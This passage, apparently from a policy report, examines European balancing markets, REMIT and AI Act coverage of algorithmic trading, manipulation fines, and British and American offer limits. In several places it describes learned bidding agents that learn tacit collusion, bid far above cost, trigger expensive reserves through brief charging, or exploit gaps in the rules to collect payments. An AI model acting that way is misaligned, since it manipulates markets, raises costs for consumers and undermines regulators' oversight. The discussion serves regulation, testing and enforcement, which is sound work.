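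An operator can also refuse to buy some of its reserve above a set price. In the earlier shortage of 100 MW, it could take the first 60 MW at €90 per MWh and decline the remaining 40 MW at €1,000. This weakens a seller's market power because a very high bid may be rejected. However, part of the imbalance then stays on the grid and uses up other safety margins. The operators' 2024 proposals included this kind of price-sensitive demand for aFRR.

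More competition from abroad would address the cause of the high bids more directly. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that the number of operators connected to PICASSO and MARI grew rapidly between June 2025 and May 2026. Foreign competition helps only when the cross-border lines have spare capacity, however. The platforms get only the capacity left over from intraday trading, and bidders can anticipate when congestion will shield them from foreign rivals.

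### Moving batteries into controlled reserves

Operators could prevent many overshoots by bringing batteries into the reserve markets, where they can cover a 100 MW shortage by activating 100 MW of capacity instead of having every battery respond to the price. Tolstrup and colleagues consider such control essential for large, fast and security-critical corrections.

Belgium combines the two approaches. Plants above 25 MW must offer all their flexibility to Elia, while owners of smaller equipment can choose between selling reserves and implicit balancing. Elia also wants to make reserve markets easier to enter and is developing a tool to account for expected implicit responses before Elia activates reserves. It could then activate less reserve when it expects batteries to respond anyway.

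A complete switch would exclude equipment that cannot pass the technical test or recover the cost of taking part. It would also be hard to enforce. Tolstrup and colleagues see strong signs that German firms practise implicit balancing even though it is formally prohibited.

The switch could also replace one risk with another. Implicit balancers compete with reserve providers by reducing the amount of reserve the operator needs. If they had to stop, the remaining providers would face higher demand and less competition, the conditions in which simulated agents learned to bid far above cost. This risk would be smaller if the batteries became reserve providers under many independent owners. But Tolstrup and colleagues say that once Sweden joins PICASSO, cheap reserve energy from abroad could make selling reserves in Sweden less attractive and push some equipment towards implicit balancing. In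 Belgium, however, they find that competition from abroad is making implicit balancing less profitable.

Elia is also considering a limit on how fast batteries may change their output. Such a limit greatly reduced the swings in the earlier example of 300 MW of batteries reacting to a delayed signal. It would also make it harder for batteries to charge for a single minute and then discharge. But a sudden power station failure calls for the fastest possible response, so batteries that provide frequency reserves would need to be exempt.

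### Lower rewards where the local grid is full

A response that helps the national balance can overload a local grid. Between mid-2023 and early 2024, Dutch grid operators recorded unexpected peaks at several substations, lasting from 15 minutes to several hours. The possible causes that Nguyen and colleagues name are implicit balancing, forecast errors, and reserves that TenneT activated without the local operator's knowledge.

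One proposal would keep single pricing where the local grid has room and reduce the reward for deviations where it does not. The local operator would forecast flows for the next two quarter-hours and warn TenneT and the balance responsible parties if it expected congestion. TenneT would then settle deviations that would add to the congestion at a less attractive price.

If the country has a surplus and the imbalance price is −€200 per MWh, a company that manages electric cars can receive €400 by charging them with 2 MWh more than it had scheduled. Under what Nguyen and colleagues call the two-price version, a company in a congested area would instead pay the day-ahead price for that energy. At €30 per MWh, it would pay €60, so it would have little reason to depart from its schedule. Under their dual version, it would pay the price for upward reserve.

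They tested the idea with simulated car fleets on a real distribution network in the northern Netherlands, using prices from mid-2023 to mid-2024. On three summer days, single pricing led the fleets to charge together and overload a line, mostly around one or two in the morning. The new rule removed all these overloads. It reduced the fleets' profit by 8% when it applied only in the congested area, and by 16% when it applied everywhere during congestion. Using two-price or dual pricing at all times would have cut profit by about half.

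The results for the full year were much weaker:

| Pricing during congestion | Quarter-hours with overload | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Single price | 344 | – |
| Two-price | 303 | −11.9% |
| Dual price | 292 | −15.1% |

Profit fell by less than 2% when the rule applied only locally, but about 85% of the overloaded quarter-hours remained even with dual pricing. This may be partly because the price for upward reserve was often close to zero when there was a surplus. Extra charging then cost the fleets almost nothing, so some still had a reason to charge more than planned.

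The simulation also left out batteries and cars that can feed power back into the grid. It assumed that each fleet's owner knew the current imbalance price and the customers' charging needs exactly. Real owners are less certain and may respond more cautiously, which could make overloads rarer with or without the new rule.

Firms would have to report schedules for each area, and local operators would need reliable short-term forecasts. The national operator would also lose some help with balancing. If a sunny afternoon caused a national surplus and congestion in many areas at once, the rule would discourage extra consumption in all of them, even where it would have relieved the local grid, unless the operators distinguished carefully between the directions of flow.

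### Different rules in neighbouring countries

Operators are reluctant to adopt one set of rules for all of Europe. In their June 2026 review, published by ENTSO-E for consultation, they found no evidence that broad further harmonisation would bring a net benefit. A formula that suits the average country could weaken incentives where reserves are scarce or forecasts are poor. They also want to keep dual pricing available and make it more flexible. Compass Lexecon's (2026) consulting assessment for the review did not identify a single best design either. The operators' final report is due in July 2027.

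Firms can also exploit differences in imbalance prices between countries. Suppose a firm expects to be 20 MW short for a quarter-hour in a country where it forecasts an imbalance price of €200 per MWh. If it forecasts €120 per MWh in a neighbouring country, it can transfer 20 MW from its portfolio there and leave that portfolio short instead. This saves the firm €400 but moves the shortage to the country with the weaker incentive to correct it.

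ENTSO-E acknowledges that this can happen but considers it difficult, because a firm must predict both prices and its own imbalance before cross-border trading closes. A common formula would not prevent it, since local prices would still differ. The difficulty of forecasting is a weaker safeguard against trading software built to forecast, and will become weaker still as forecasts improve.

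## European law on algorithmic trading and its enforcement

When market rules don't make a harmful strategy unprofitable, the law can still forbid it. The main EU law for this is REMIT, the 2011 regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. A revision that took effect on 7 May 2024 added duties for firms that trade by algorithm. Those duties concern orders, so they suit an agent that bids on an exchange better than one that earns the imbalance price by charging and discharging a battery.

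### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of REMIT prohibits manipulation and attempted manipulation. Apart from spreading false information, a firm manipulates the market if its conduct does one of these things or is likely to:

- send false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a wholesale energy product
- secure the price at an artificial level, unless the firm had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice
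- use a fictitious device or another deception to send such signals

The original text applied to transactions and orders. The revision added any other behaviour relating to wholesale energy products. This change matters for implicit balancing because a battery can move the price without its owner placing an order.

A Lithuanian case shows how the ban applies to balancing markets. In 2026 the energy regulator NERC fined the country's system operator, Litgrid, €21,500. *REMIT fine in Lithuania* (Aviv, 2026) traces the breach to an erroneous sell order in 2022. NERC (2026) concluded that Litgrid could have misled the market about supply and demand, and that its actions had artificially changed the price of balancing energy and therefore the imbalance price. NERC treated balancing energy as a wholesale energy product in its own right and applied Article 5 to a mistake. Only attempted manipulation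 requires intent, so the owner of a learned agent can't count on the defence that nobody told the agent to manipulate the market.

It is less certain whether the ban covers the manoeuvre described earlier, in which a battery charges for one minute to trigger an expensive reserve bid and then discharges. A regulator could argue that the price was artificial because the battery charged only to raise it. The owner could reply that the charging was real consumption, that the operator measured it correctly, and that any large battery moves the price. Much would depend on why the battery charged. Investigators can look for a human trader's motive in messages and phone calls, but for a learned agent they would need its reward function, its training data and a comparison with a steady schedule that delivers the same total energy.

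### What Article 5a requires

Article 5a of REMIT, added in the 2024 revision, applies to algorithmic trading. Under REMIT's definition, a firm trades algorithmically when software sets parameters of its wholesale energy orders by itself, with little or no human involvement. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition does not depend on how the program got its strategy, so it covers both a two-threshold rule and a neural network.

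According to ACER, a firm that trades this way must:

- have effective risk controls, including trading limits that stop erroneous orders and prevent its systems from contributing to a disorderly market
- prepare for failures of its trading systems
- test the systems fully and monitor them properly
- notify ACER and the regulator of the country where it is registered

The national regulator may also demand a description of the firm's strategies, its trading parameters and its controls. The firm must keep these records for five years.

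Many firms seem to have ignored the duty to notify. By early 2026, 671 had declared algorithmic trading, which ACER considers too few given how much automated trading its analysts see. They made up 3% of registered firms, but that figure overstates the problem because most registered firms rarely or never trade on organised marketplaces. Only 1,655 firms traded electricity there for same-day delivery in the first quarter of 2026, and if all 671 were among them, they would make up 41%.

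### A battery controller that never places an order

ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) lists examples of software that does and does not fall under the duty to notify. The first four rows of the table follow ACER's examples. The last two apply the same definition to balancing, which the letter does not cover.

| Software | Must the firm notify? | Reason |
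|---|---|---|
| In-house program that sets the price or size of orders | Yes | It determines order parameters |
| Vendor's program that does the same | Yes | Its complexity and origin don't matter |
| Program that suggests trades to a person | No | A person checks the suggestion and acts |
| Program that forwards orders unchanged | No | It determines no parameters |
| Agent that sets bids for balancing energy | Probably | NERC treats balancing energy as a wholesale product |
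| Controller that only reacts to the imbalance price | Probably not | It places no order |

Hendrickx and colleagues simulated a 10 MW battery with one program for the reserve commitment and a learned agent that used the remaining power for implicit balancing. If a firm ran this system in a live market, Article 5a might well cover the first program, because that program would decide the size of an offer. The learned agent would probably fall outside it, although the agent makes a new decision every minute.

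The definition should arguably include such controllers. ACER exempts programs that suggest trades because a person decides whether to act on the suggestions, but a battery controller acts on the grid without human involvement. Several controllers reacting together can also cause the disorder that Article 5a is meant to prevent. However, the wording of the definition favours excluding them. Every parameter it lists belongs to an order, whereas discharging a battery is a physical act whose price the system operator calculates afterwards. A regulator also needs a clear legal basis to fine a firm.

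Many companies with batteries also trade by algorithm on an intraday exchange, so they must notify regulators. They declare that they use algorithms, but not what each one does. A regulator that asked for records of the trading strategy might therefore receive a full account of the exchange orders and nothing about the controller that determined whether to deliver the energy. Article 5 would still apply to the controller's behaviour, but REMIT might not require the firm to test the controller in advance.

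### Testing and documenting a learned agent

Article 5a has no separate rules for learned agents, so a firm must work out what the general duties mean for a strategy that nobody wrote down. Two prices fully describe a simple threshold rule, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from a neural network's weights. A more useful record would contain the reward function, the data the agent receives, the period and market rules it trained on, and the limits on its actions.

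Replaying recorded prices, as most published studies did, cannot reveal manipulation, so a firm needs a simulator that recalculates the price every minute from the agent's output. The firm should also test the agent with extreme prices and frozen data.

Retraining makes record-keeping harder. A firm that retrains its agent every month will have used 60 versions in five years, and each can behave differently even if the reward never changes. Investigations often start long after the event, so the firm would need to keep every version to reproduce a particular decision. A log of the agent's inputs and actions would also help. One entry a minute comes to about 2.6 million entries in five years, which is easy to store, but it isn't clear that Article 5a requires such a detailed log.

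Trading limits work best when they are enforced outside the agent's neural network. If separate software rejects any bid beyond ±€1,000 per MWh, the limit holds whatever the agent has learned. A person could approve exceptions in a real shortage, when a higher price may reflect a genuine cost. Stopping an agent that controls a large fleet of batteries needs more care than cancelling its orders on an exchange. A sudden stop could unbalance the grid, so a safe stop would reduce output gradually.

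### Software bought from a vendor

A firm that buys its bidding software still has to notify regulators that it engages in algorithmic trading. ACER applies this duty to vendor algorithms of any complexity and gives PowerBot, a commercial trading product, as an example. The firm also remains responsible for testing and monitoring a program whose code it may never have seen. It would need a contract that requires the vendor to share test results, warn it before each update and let it give records to a regulator. A small battery owner may have little power to negotiate such terms.

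Who counts as the trader depends on the arrangement. If the owner sends orders through rented online software, ACER considers the owner the only trader. If the owner delegates trading to an optimisation company, that company decides on the orders and presumably has to notify. In direct electronic access, an exchange member lets another firm send orders under the member's trading code. The member must declare this access, and the other firm must itself register as a market participant. ACER has found firms reporting this information incorrectly, which makes it harder to tell whose strategy produced an order.

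From 29 October 2027, transaction reports will include a code for the algorithm that placed or concluded the trade. This could help regulators spot the kind of pattern Eschenbaum found among Australian batteries with the same software provider, but only if they can tell from the codes that two firms use the same product. If each firm invents its own code, ACER could follow one firm's algorithm over time but not compare it with another firm's. The code is also part of the reports on standard energy contracts, so a battery that merely deviates from its schedule will not appear there.

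### How bots flooded the Spanish exchange

The clearest European cases of manipulation by algorithm come from Spain's continuous intraday market. In 2024 the regulator CNMC sanctioned Neuro Energía y Gestión, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia for breaching Article 5 of REMIT. The decisions were open to appeal.

According to ACER, the exchange, OMIE, queued orders by time of arrival in 2022. When new transmission capacity to France became available, the first sellers in the queue got the best-paying buyers. The firms' bots allegedly submitted large numbers of orders, most of which were not genuine and did not meet OMIE's minimum requirements for validation, to strain the computer that formed the queue so that the firms' few genuine sell orders would come out at the front.

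Suppose two French buyers each want 10 MWh, one at €200 per MWh and the other at €150, and two Spanish firms would both sell at €100. The first seller in the queue receives €2,000 and the second receives €1,500. The €500 difference depends entirely on position in the queue, so a lower price would not have helped the second seller.

The breaches by Gesternova and Axpo lasted from 30 September to 30 December 2022. Neuro Energía's lasted from 23 August 2022 to 15 March 2023, and Agence Europe reported its fine in *Spanish regulator CNMC fines Neuro Energía y Gestión €1,081,502* (2024). OMIE had noticed disruptive traffic before these breaches and set rules for monitoring bots in April 2022, but the rules evidently did not stop it. In March 2023 Spain changed the queue to rank orders by price, which removed the advantage of arriving first.

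ACER calls the programs bots and does not mention learning. A short script can send invalid orders in bulk. The scheme also exploited the workings of OMIE's computer, which the simulators used to train bidding agents leave out, so a person probably devised it. An agent that kept learning on the live exchange could in principle learn that sending more messages improved its results. A limit on the number of orders would block both a script and a learning agent from doing this. The Spanish conduct predates Article 5a, which now requires firms to have controls against this kind of disruption.

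### Abusive bids in balancing markets

In October 2026 Estonia's Competition Authority fined Futugrid Technologies €16,000 for manipulating the wholesale electricity market, as Äripäev's *Energiamüüja sai turuhinnaga manipuleerimise eest trahvi* (2026) reported. The compliance news service GRIP attributes the fine to a bid of −€9,999 per MWh and links it to closer scrutiny of balancing markets with few traders. According to EEA Grants, a European funding programme, Futugrid is a small company that developed a system that briefly cuts customers' electricity use when demand is high.

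If this was an offer to absorb surplus energy, the firm was asking to be paid €9,999 for every MWh it took. A 2 MW bid accepted for a quarter of an hour would have earned about €5,000. Under marginal pricing, the operator would have paid other providers the same price, so 40 MW from them would have cost it about another €100,000. The harm from such a bid can therefore be many times both the bidder's revenue and a fine of €16,000.

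It is unclear whether a person or a program chose the price, and there is no known link to a learned agent. A price one euro short of −€10,000 looks like one that a person typed or a default setting supplied. But a learned agent allowed to bid that low could also end up at the limit, as some simulated agents did when the operator could not do without them.

A more expensive case came to light in Austria in November 2026. *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* (Groll, 2026) reports that about two years earlier the system operator APG had too much electricity on its grid and too few providers to absorb it. The last available offer cost €15,000 per MWh, the European price limit at the time. All the other active providers received the same price, and the episode cost APG about €5 million extra.

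APG passed the case to the regulator, E-Control, which concluded that the firm had made the offer with abusive intent. Much of the flexibility in its operating plan did not exist, and neighbouring countries had to supply the correction. E-Control fined the firm €200,000, though the fine was not yet final. This is 4% of the €5 million in extra costs, which customers paid through their grid charges. Most of that money, however, may have gone to providers that had done nothing wrong. Austria's current electricity act, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 181 ElWG Strafbestimmungen gegen Marktmissbrauch*, allows fines of up to €5 million for manipulation, but an earlier law may have applied to this offer.

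Groll mentions no algorithm. A learned agent could still commit a similar breach by offering 10 MW from a nearly empty battery, if its training never penalised failure to deliver. The price alone may have been legal, but a provider that offers capacity it cannot deliver misleads the operator about supply, whatever the price.

Fines in small markets can be low because they depend on the offender's size. Energy Community (2025), which extends EU energy rules to neighbouring countries, describes a Ukrainian fine of about €22,000 over distorted balancing prices. The law capped the fine at 10% of the firm's annual turnover in the wholesale market. The regulator also recommended that the firm set up an internal compliance system by April 2026.

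### Who watches the balancing markets

ACER screens trading data and passes suspicious cases to national regulators, which investigate and impose fines. Its system receives more than 80 million transaction records a day. In the year to March 2026, ACER notified national regulators of 25 instances of suspicious behaviour. Published fines under REMIT in the same period totalled just over €1.2 million for all forms of breach, including a single Spanish fine of €1 million. These figures are weak evidence of how common manipulation is, since many cases take years and ACER had 453 under review.

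In August 2026 ACER (2026) announced an article in its quarterly on how it is adapting surveillance to algorithmic trading. *ACER highlights ‘balanced approach’ to regulate algo trading in energy markets* (Bulusu, 2026) summarises ACER's position as keeping the efficiency gains of algorithmic trading while making enforcement keep pace with its speed and scale. GRIP's *ACER tightens algo trading as Hungarian spoofing penalty signals crackdown* describes an effort to track high-frequency and automated order flows. Such tracking is well suited to detecting the Spanish scheme, but it would miss a battery that worsens the imbalance for one minute, because that battery sends no orders.

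System operators are better placed to detect this. They have meter data for individual sites, which the Dutch grid operators used to link the 2024 swings to four large connections. In Austria, APG raised the alarm. Under the first REMIT reporting rules, from 2014, firms had to report balancing contracts to ACER only on request, so most of the evidence stayed with national bodies. But regulators cannot rely on system operators alone, because an operator can itself be the offender, as in the Litgrid case.

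ACER and the European Commission asked participants about surveillance at their REMIT workshop in June 2026. ACER's *Main takeaways* records that 91% of 74 voters wanted more cooperation between authorities, with balancing markets as one of the examples. Of 70 voters, 73% agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including the use of AI, and 72% of 72 voters thought the current set-up could be trusted. The votes show how an interested audience responded to prepared statements, and they do not commit ACER to anything. The statement on cooperation also covered financial energy products, so some of its supporters may have had little interest in balancing.

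National regulators also need staff who can examine trading software. The head of the Estonian authority that fined Futugrid said in November 2026 that its budget was barely enough to review prices and left little for market supervision. Daily Baltic's *Competition Authority seeks more funding or lower oversight fees* (2026) puts that budget at about €1.6 million a year and says the state expected to collect nearly €2.5 million in fees meant for such oversight. Rerunning 60 versions of a learned agent in a realistic market simulator would be a large project for an authority with that budget.

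### Tacit collusion under competition law

EU competition law mainly addresses what firms do together, whereas a single firm can commit manipulation. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice held that firms must set their policy independently but may adapt intelligently to what competitors do. In *Woodpulp* (1993), it held that parallel pricing proves a concerted practice only if no other plausible explanation exists.

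Suppose two battery owners buy different bidding software, never communicate and see only public prices. Each agent learns that a low bid today brings a low bid from the rival tomorrow, and both end up bidding high. On the usual reading of these judgments, this is lawful, because each firm has only adapted to the other and the high bids have other plausible explanations, such as scarcity or the value of saving energy for later.

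The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much as an employee is. The firm is therefore responsible for its agent's conduct, but a regulator would still have to show that the conduct is illegal. It could try to show that competing firms' agents had communicated through their bids, for example if one repeatedly made offers that lost money and served only as a signal. It would be difficult to prove that two neural networks had communicated in this way, and that the law should treat this as contact between firms.

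Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold collectively. The conditions for collective dominance resemble those for tacit collusion. Firms must be able to observe one another and punish deviations, and customers and outsiders must be unable to undo the result. Dominance itself is legal, and authorities seldom treat a high price alone as an abuse. They more often use the conditions for collective dominance to block mergers that would make tacit collusion easier.

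REMIT might cover conduct that competition law does not, because a firm can breach it by securing an artificial price without any agreement with others. A regulator could argue that a price kept high by learned punishment does not reflect supply and demand. But a high bid from a battery that can deliver does not mislead anyone about the available capacity, and the market rules allow it up to the price limit. If REMIT's ban on manipulation covered every price above the competitive level, it would also cover ordinary market power and some prices that reflect real scarcity.

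In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that authorities prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival's price cut, and test software to find them. A developer can remove competitors' prices from an agent's inputs or change its training, whereas a court cannot sensibly order a manager to forget those prices. Collusion also raises prices for buyers by the same amount whether or not the sellers have met.

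However, the pricing experiments described earlier show that it is hard to tell learned punishment from poor exploration, even with full access to the agents. A broad prohibition could also catch software that merely follows market prices. Nearly all the evidence for the danger comes from simulations, and changing the auction rules may be an easier way to lower prices than proving what a network has learned. These objections are strong against fines for past prices, but weaker against a duty to test agents for such behaviour before use, which would build on Article 5a.

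Shared software differs because the firms have a common supplier. In Denmark, 46 combined heat and power plants and three other plants let the company Effekthandel set their prices in reserve auctions. The Danish Competition Council ruled in 2023 that the parties had made this arrangement to raise prices and had broken competition law. An appeals board upheld the decision, and in 2025 a court also found the agreements illegal in six test cases. The system operator Energinet is claiming about 150 million kroner (€20 million), according to B.T.'s *Energinet kræver erstatning efter kraftvarmeværkers priskoordinering* (2026).

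Replacing Effekthandel with a program would not have made the arrangement legal. A vendor that calculates each client's bids separately faces less legal risk, even if the bids often move together. Cases between these two are harder. In *VM Remonts* (2016), where a consultant had prepared competing tenders for several companies, the Court of Justice held that a client is liable only if it directed the consultant, knowingly contributed to the plan, or could have foreseen the coordination and accepted the risk. A battery owner whose vendor advertises higher prices across its whole fleet would have trouble claiming ignorance. An owner with no reason to suspect coordination might not be liable, even if bidding data of the kind Eschenbaum analysed showed it.

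### Whether the AI Act covers trading agents

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and ensure that the system is accurate and robust. High-risk systems include those intended as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

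A learned bidding agent almost certainly counts as an AI system under the AI Act, because it infers from data how to act. It is much less likely to count as a safety component, because its purpose is to earn money and the grid can operate without it. The Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's safety, and give water pressure monitoring as an example. On the grid, that description better fits protection equipment and the operator's reserves.

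The argument for including some agents rests on a broader definition elsewhere in the Act, under which a safety component can also be one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A program that controls several hundred megawatts of batteries could cause a sudden imbalance if it failed, and TenneT warned that the Dutch swings threatened the stability of the whole continental grid. The case is stronger for software that delivers frequency reserves, because the operator depends on it during a disturbance. But the operator holds reserves against the loss of a large unit, so the failure of one fleet should not by itself endanger anyone.

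The Act also assesses systems one at a time, according to their intended purpose. The herd behaviour described earlier comes from many agents, each of which may work as intended, so a provider could test and document its own agent thoroughly without learning how it would behave alongside a hundred others. The Act does not normally cover programs that only execute rules written by people. REMIT makes no such distinction, but Article 5a applies only to algorithms that generate orders, so a battery controller that uses two fixed thresholds and never bids probably falls outside both Article 5a and the AI Act.

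If all trading agents were treated as high-risk, small battery owners and software firms would find the paperwork hardest to afford, which could leave more capacity with a few large vendors. Some firms might also go back to threshold rules that respond less intelligently to the grid. The operator could address the physical danger more directly through conditions in its contracts, such as limits on how fast a fleet may change its output. These conditions would apply to both learned and hand-written software.

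## Offer limits and conduct rules in Great Britain, the United States and Australia

EU law rarely treats a high price alone as an offence, but Great Britain and most of the United States limit what a seller may charge when the operator has few alternatives. These limits apply whether a trader, a script or a trained AI agent chose the price. Australia relies more on a general price cap and on rules about honest bidding.

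### British limits on excessive prices

When Scottish wind farms produce more than the lines to England can carry, the British operator, NESO, pays for less output in the north and more in the south. Only a few units may be in the right place, which gives them market power. The Transmission Constraint Licence Condition, introduced in 2012, prohibits licensed generators from obtaining an "excessive benefit" from bids to reduce output during a constraint. Ofgem (2024) explains in its guidance how it judges whether a bid is excessive, and it still applied that guidance in June 2026.

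The 588 MW Beatrice offshore wind farm agreed to pay £33.14 million for breaching the condition, in the largest of five cases that Ofgem listed in 2024. Its bids did not properly reflect a saving under its subsidy contract. Such a saving arises when, for example, a wind farm has sold power at £100 per MWh and owes the subsidy scheme £30 for each MWh it generates, because market prices are above its guaranteed price. If NESO tells it to generate less, it keeps the £100 and avoids the £30 for each MWh it doesn't generate. It could pay NESO up to £30 per MWh without losing money, so if it instead charges NESO £10, it ends up £40 per MWh better off than if it had generated.

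Beatrice described its breach as inadvertent. According to Ofgem's *Drax Pumped Storage Limited pays £6.12 million for breaching Generation Licence*, the owner of the Cruachan pumped-storage plant also described its breach as inadvertent, and paid £6.12 million. Both firms had to pay even though they said they had meant no harm, and the owner of a learned agent should expect the same treatment. Ofgem also criticised Beatrice for giving its compliance no meaningful consideration and for failing to document what little it gave.

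A second condition, in force since October 2023, covers plants that need more than an hour at zero output before they can restart. In earlier winters, some gas plants cancelled their evening output at short notice, and NESO had to pay very high prices to keep them running. Under the condition, a plant that cancels its planned output after 5:00 on the day of delivery may not obtain an excessive benefit from its later offers.

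The condition does not cover plants that announce a shutdown before the day begins at 5:00. On 8 January 2025, two gas plants that had told NESO before 5:00 that they would switch off at around 13:00 received between £2,900 and £5,750 per MWh to keep running into the evening. NESO spent about £20 million on balancing that day, more than four times the 2024 daily average, and slightly over £19 million went to three gas plants. Ofgem (2025) found that the condition had moderated prices after late cancellations, but saw no clear trend of plants cancelling earlier to avoid it. An agent trained in a simulator that included the 5:00 boundary could easily learn to cancel earlier. The condition does not restrict batteries, because they restart in seconds.

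### When a battery sells the same energy repeatedly

A battery that NESO stops from discharging still has its energy and can sell it again. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026) explains how this raises costs even when the battery's bids are reasonable.

For example, the operator of a 50 MW battery in an area with too much wind power could sell 25 MWh for one half-hour at the national price of £60 per MWh, for £1,500. NESO can't let the battery discharge, so it accepts the operator's bid to pay £55 per MWh for not delivering. The operator returns £1,375, keeps £125 and still has the energy. NESO buys the missing 25 MWh from a gas plant in the south at £100 per MWh, so its net cost is £1,125. The operator then sells the same energy for a later half-hour. If this happens eight times, the operator gains £1,000 and NESO pays a net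 £9,000.

The battery's bid is close to the £60 it expects from reselling, so its benefit may well not be excessive. Most of the cost comes from replacing the energy, which the licence condition does not regulate. NESO estimates that re-trading cost £99 million in the year to March 2026, up from £64 million the year before. Pumped storage accounted for about 80% of the total over the two years, but the monthly cost linked to batteries rose from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026.

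These figures are approximate because NESO counted increases in a unit's planned output within 12 hours of an accepted bid, some of which had other causes, and left out any fall in wholesale prices from the extra sales. Units also re-trade for reasons other than profit. Contracts for frequency services and other reserves can require a battery to discharge to keep its charge within limits, and units with these contracts caused 77% of the battery cost.

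Ofgem expects storage owners to base their bids on the average forecast value of the energy they keep. If resale prices of £40, £60 and £80 per MWh are equally likely, an owner who bids only £40 gains an expected £20 per MWh. Owners must also consider how often NESO will accept their bids, because a £5 margin may be reasonable once but add up to an excessive total over dozens of acceptances. Ofgem suggests a very low margin throughout, or a higher one on the first bid and almost none afterwards.

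Re-trading is legal, but an owner must give NESO its best estimate of what each unit will do. If it schedules an otherwise unprofitable discharge, intending to worsen a constraint and collect bid payments for reducing output, this is likely to be market manipulation under the British version of REMIT. Ofgem says firms should have protections that stop their algorithms from seeking these payments by moving output into periods when NESO is likely to curtail it.

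A learned agent could develop this behaviour simply because accepted bids increase its reward. Its schedule might look the same as that of a battery that discharges because the national price is high. Running the agent again with the expected bid profits removed could distinguish the two cases. If it no longer scheduled the discharge, those profits were probably the reason for it.

The constraint condition also has gaps for storage. It covers bids to cancel a planned discharge, but not offers to cancel planned charging. In an area short of power, a battery can repeatedly plan to charge and have NESO pay it not to. Ofgem's *Update on the Transmission Constraint Licence Condition call for input* (2025) reports some concerning behaviour of this kind, with limited effects so far. Small generators without a licence are exempt, which could include a 50 MW battery like the one in the example. Ofgem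 decided against consulting on wider coverage or an explicit price cap. A cap would be complex to administer, and sellers might treat it as a target, as some learned agents did with bid limits in simulated auctions.

### Ofgem's guidance on AI

The pricing and trading section of Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) warns that firms could breach competition law if they use AI to fix bids or exchange sensitive price information. Firms are responsible for the tools they buy as well as those they build, and IT managers can be personally responsible for breaches of competition law. If AI causes a firm to break its obligations, this neither excuses nor mitigates the breach.

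Ofgem's guidance describes good practice and creates no new offences, but the underlying laws carry penalties of up to 10% of turnover, and courts can disqualify directors for up to 15 years over competition breaches. Ofgem also asks firms to keep an audit trail showing that they have tested an AI system for possible breaches of competition law. This is demanding because Ofgem acknowledges in the same document that AI systems cannot be fully tested or explained, and gives reinforcement learning as an example.

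Ofgem is now considering what evidence firms should produce. Its call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), closed in August and covers trading and system balancing but proposes no new requirements. It suggests that firms examine how AI affects the wider energy system as well as how each model performs. This could help with herd behaviour if it led to joint tests of many agents. According to *AI technical sandbox*, Ofgem is also going ahead with a pilot "sandbox", a controlled environment for trying out AI systems before live use.

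### How American operators replace high offers

American market operators use automatic checks, known as offer mitigation, to replace some high offers before they can affect the price. Many of these checks test whether a supplier is pivotal, meaning the operator could not meet demand without it.

Suppose a congested area needs 100 MW from local suppliers, and four companies offer 60, 50, 40 and 30 MW. Without the largest company, the other three could still supply 120 MW, so no company is pivotal alone. PJM, which runs the largest American market, and California's operator use a stricter version that also removes the two largest competitors:

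R = (total supply − two largest competitors − supplier tested) / demand

A supplier fails if R is 1 or less. For the 60 MW company, R = (180 − 50 − 40 − 60) / 100 = 0.3, so it fails, and so do the other three. If eight companies each offered 30 MW, R would be (240 − 90) / 100 = 1.5, and all would pass.

When a supplier fails a test, the operator can replace its offer with one based on cost. A gas plant that costs $40 per MWh to run and is offered at $200 might have its offer cut to $44, which includes a 10% margin. The stricter test reduces the scope for tacit collusion as well as market power, because it accounts for the possibility that three companies might hold back supply together, without requiring evidence that they did. But eight companies that passed could still learn to keep prices high, undetected by the test.

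Operators in New York, New England and the Midwest compare offers with a reference level for each unit. They replace an offer if it exceeds the reference by a set amount and would also raise the market price substantially. With a reference of $40 and a permitted excess of $100, an agent could learn to offer $139. Operators often base the reference level on the unit's offers that were accepted in competitive conditions over the previous 90 days. An agent that slowly raised its offers might therefore raise its own limit, although competition during those periods should restrain it.

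### What stored energy costs

The operator can reasonably estimate a gas plant's cost from its fuel bill, but a battery's main cost of selling now is often the later sale it gives up.

For example, if a battery charges at $30 per MWh and loses 15% of the energy in storage, each MWh it delivers costs about $35 in electricity and perhaps $10 in wear. With a 10% margin, a cost-based offer would be about $50. If the price at 16:00 is $60, the operator discharges the battery, so it is empty when the price reaches $200 at 19:00. The owner forgoes $140 per MWh, and the grid lacks the energy when it is most valuable.

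Since 2021, California has used a special formula to set offer limits for batteries. In the real-time market, the formula takes the higher of the cost of charging plus wear and the estimated value of selling the energy later, then adds 10%. For a four-hour battery, the estimate is the fourth-highest hourly price of the day. If the four highest prices are $200, $160, $140 and $120, and the estimate exceeds the cost of charging plus wear, the limit is $132. A battery offering at that limit would keep its energy at 16:00 if the price then was below $132.

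This estimate can still be wrong. A half-full battery can sell for only two hours, so its last MWh is worth $160, more than the formula allows. A looser limit would protect such batteries but make it easier for others to withhold power. A learned agent may have a better forecast than the operator, but the operator cannot simply accept its estimate, because an agent trained for profit could gain from overstating it.

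### Intent and recklessness in American law

Mitigation checks the price of an offer, while the federal anti-manipulation rule prohibits fraud and deception in wholesale electricity markets. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) adopted the rule in Order No. 670 in 2006. To prove a violation, FERC must show that a firm acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. The rule is modelled on securities law, which defines recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care when the danger of misleading others was known or obvious.

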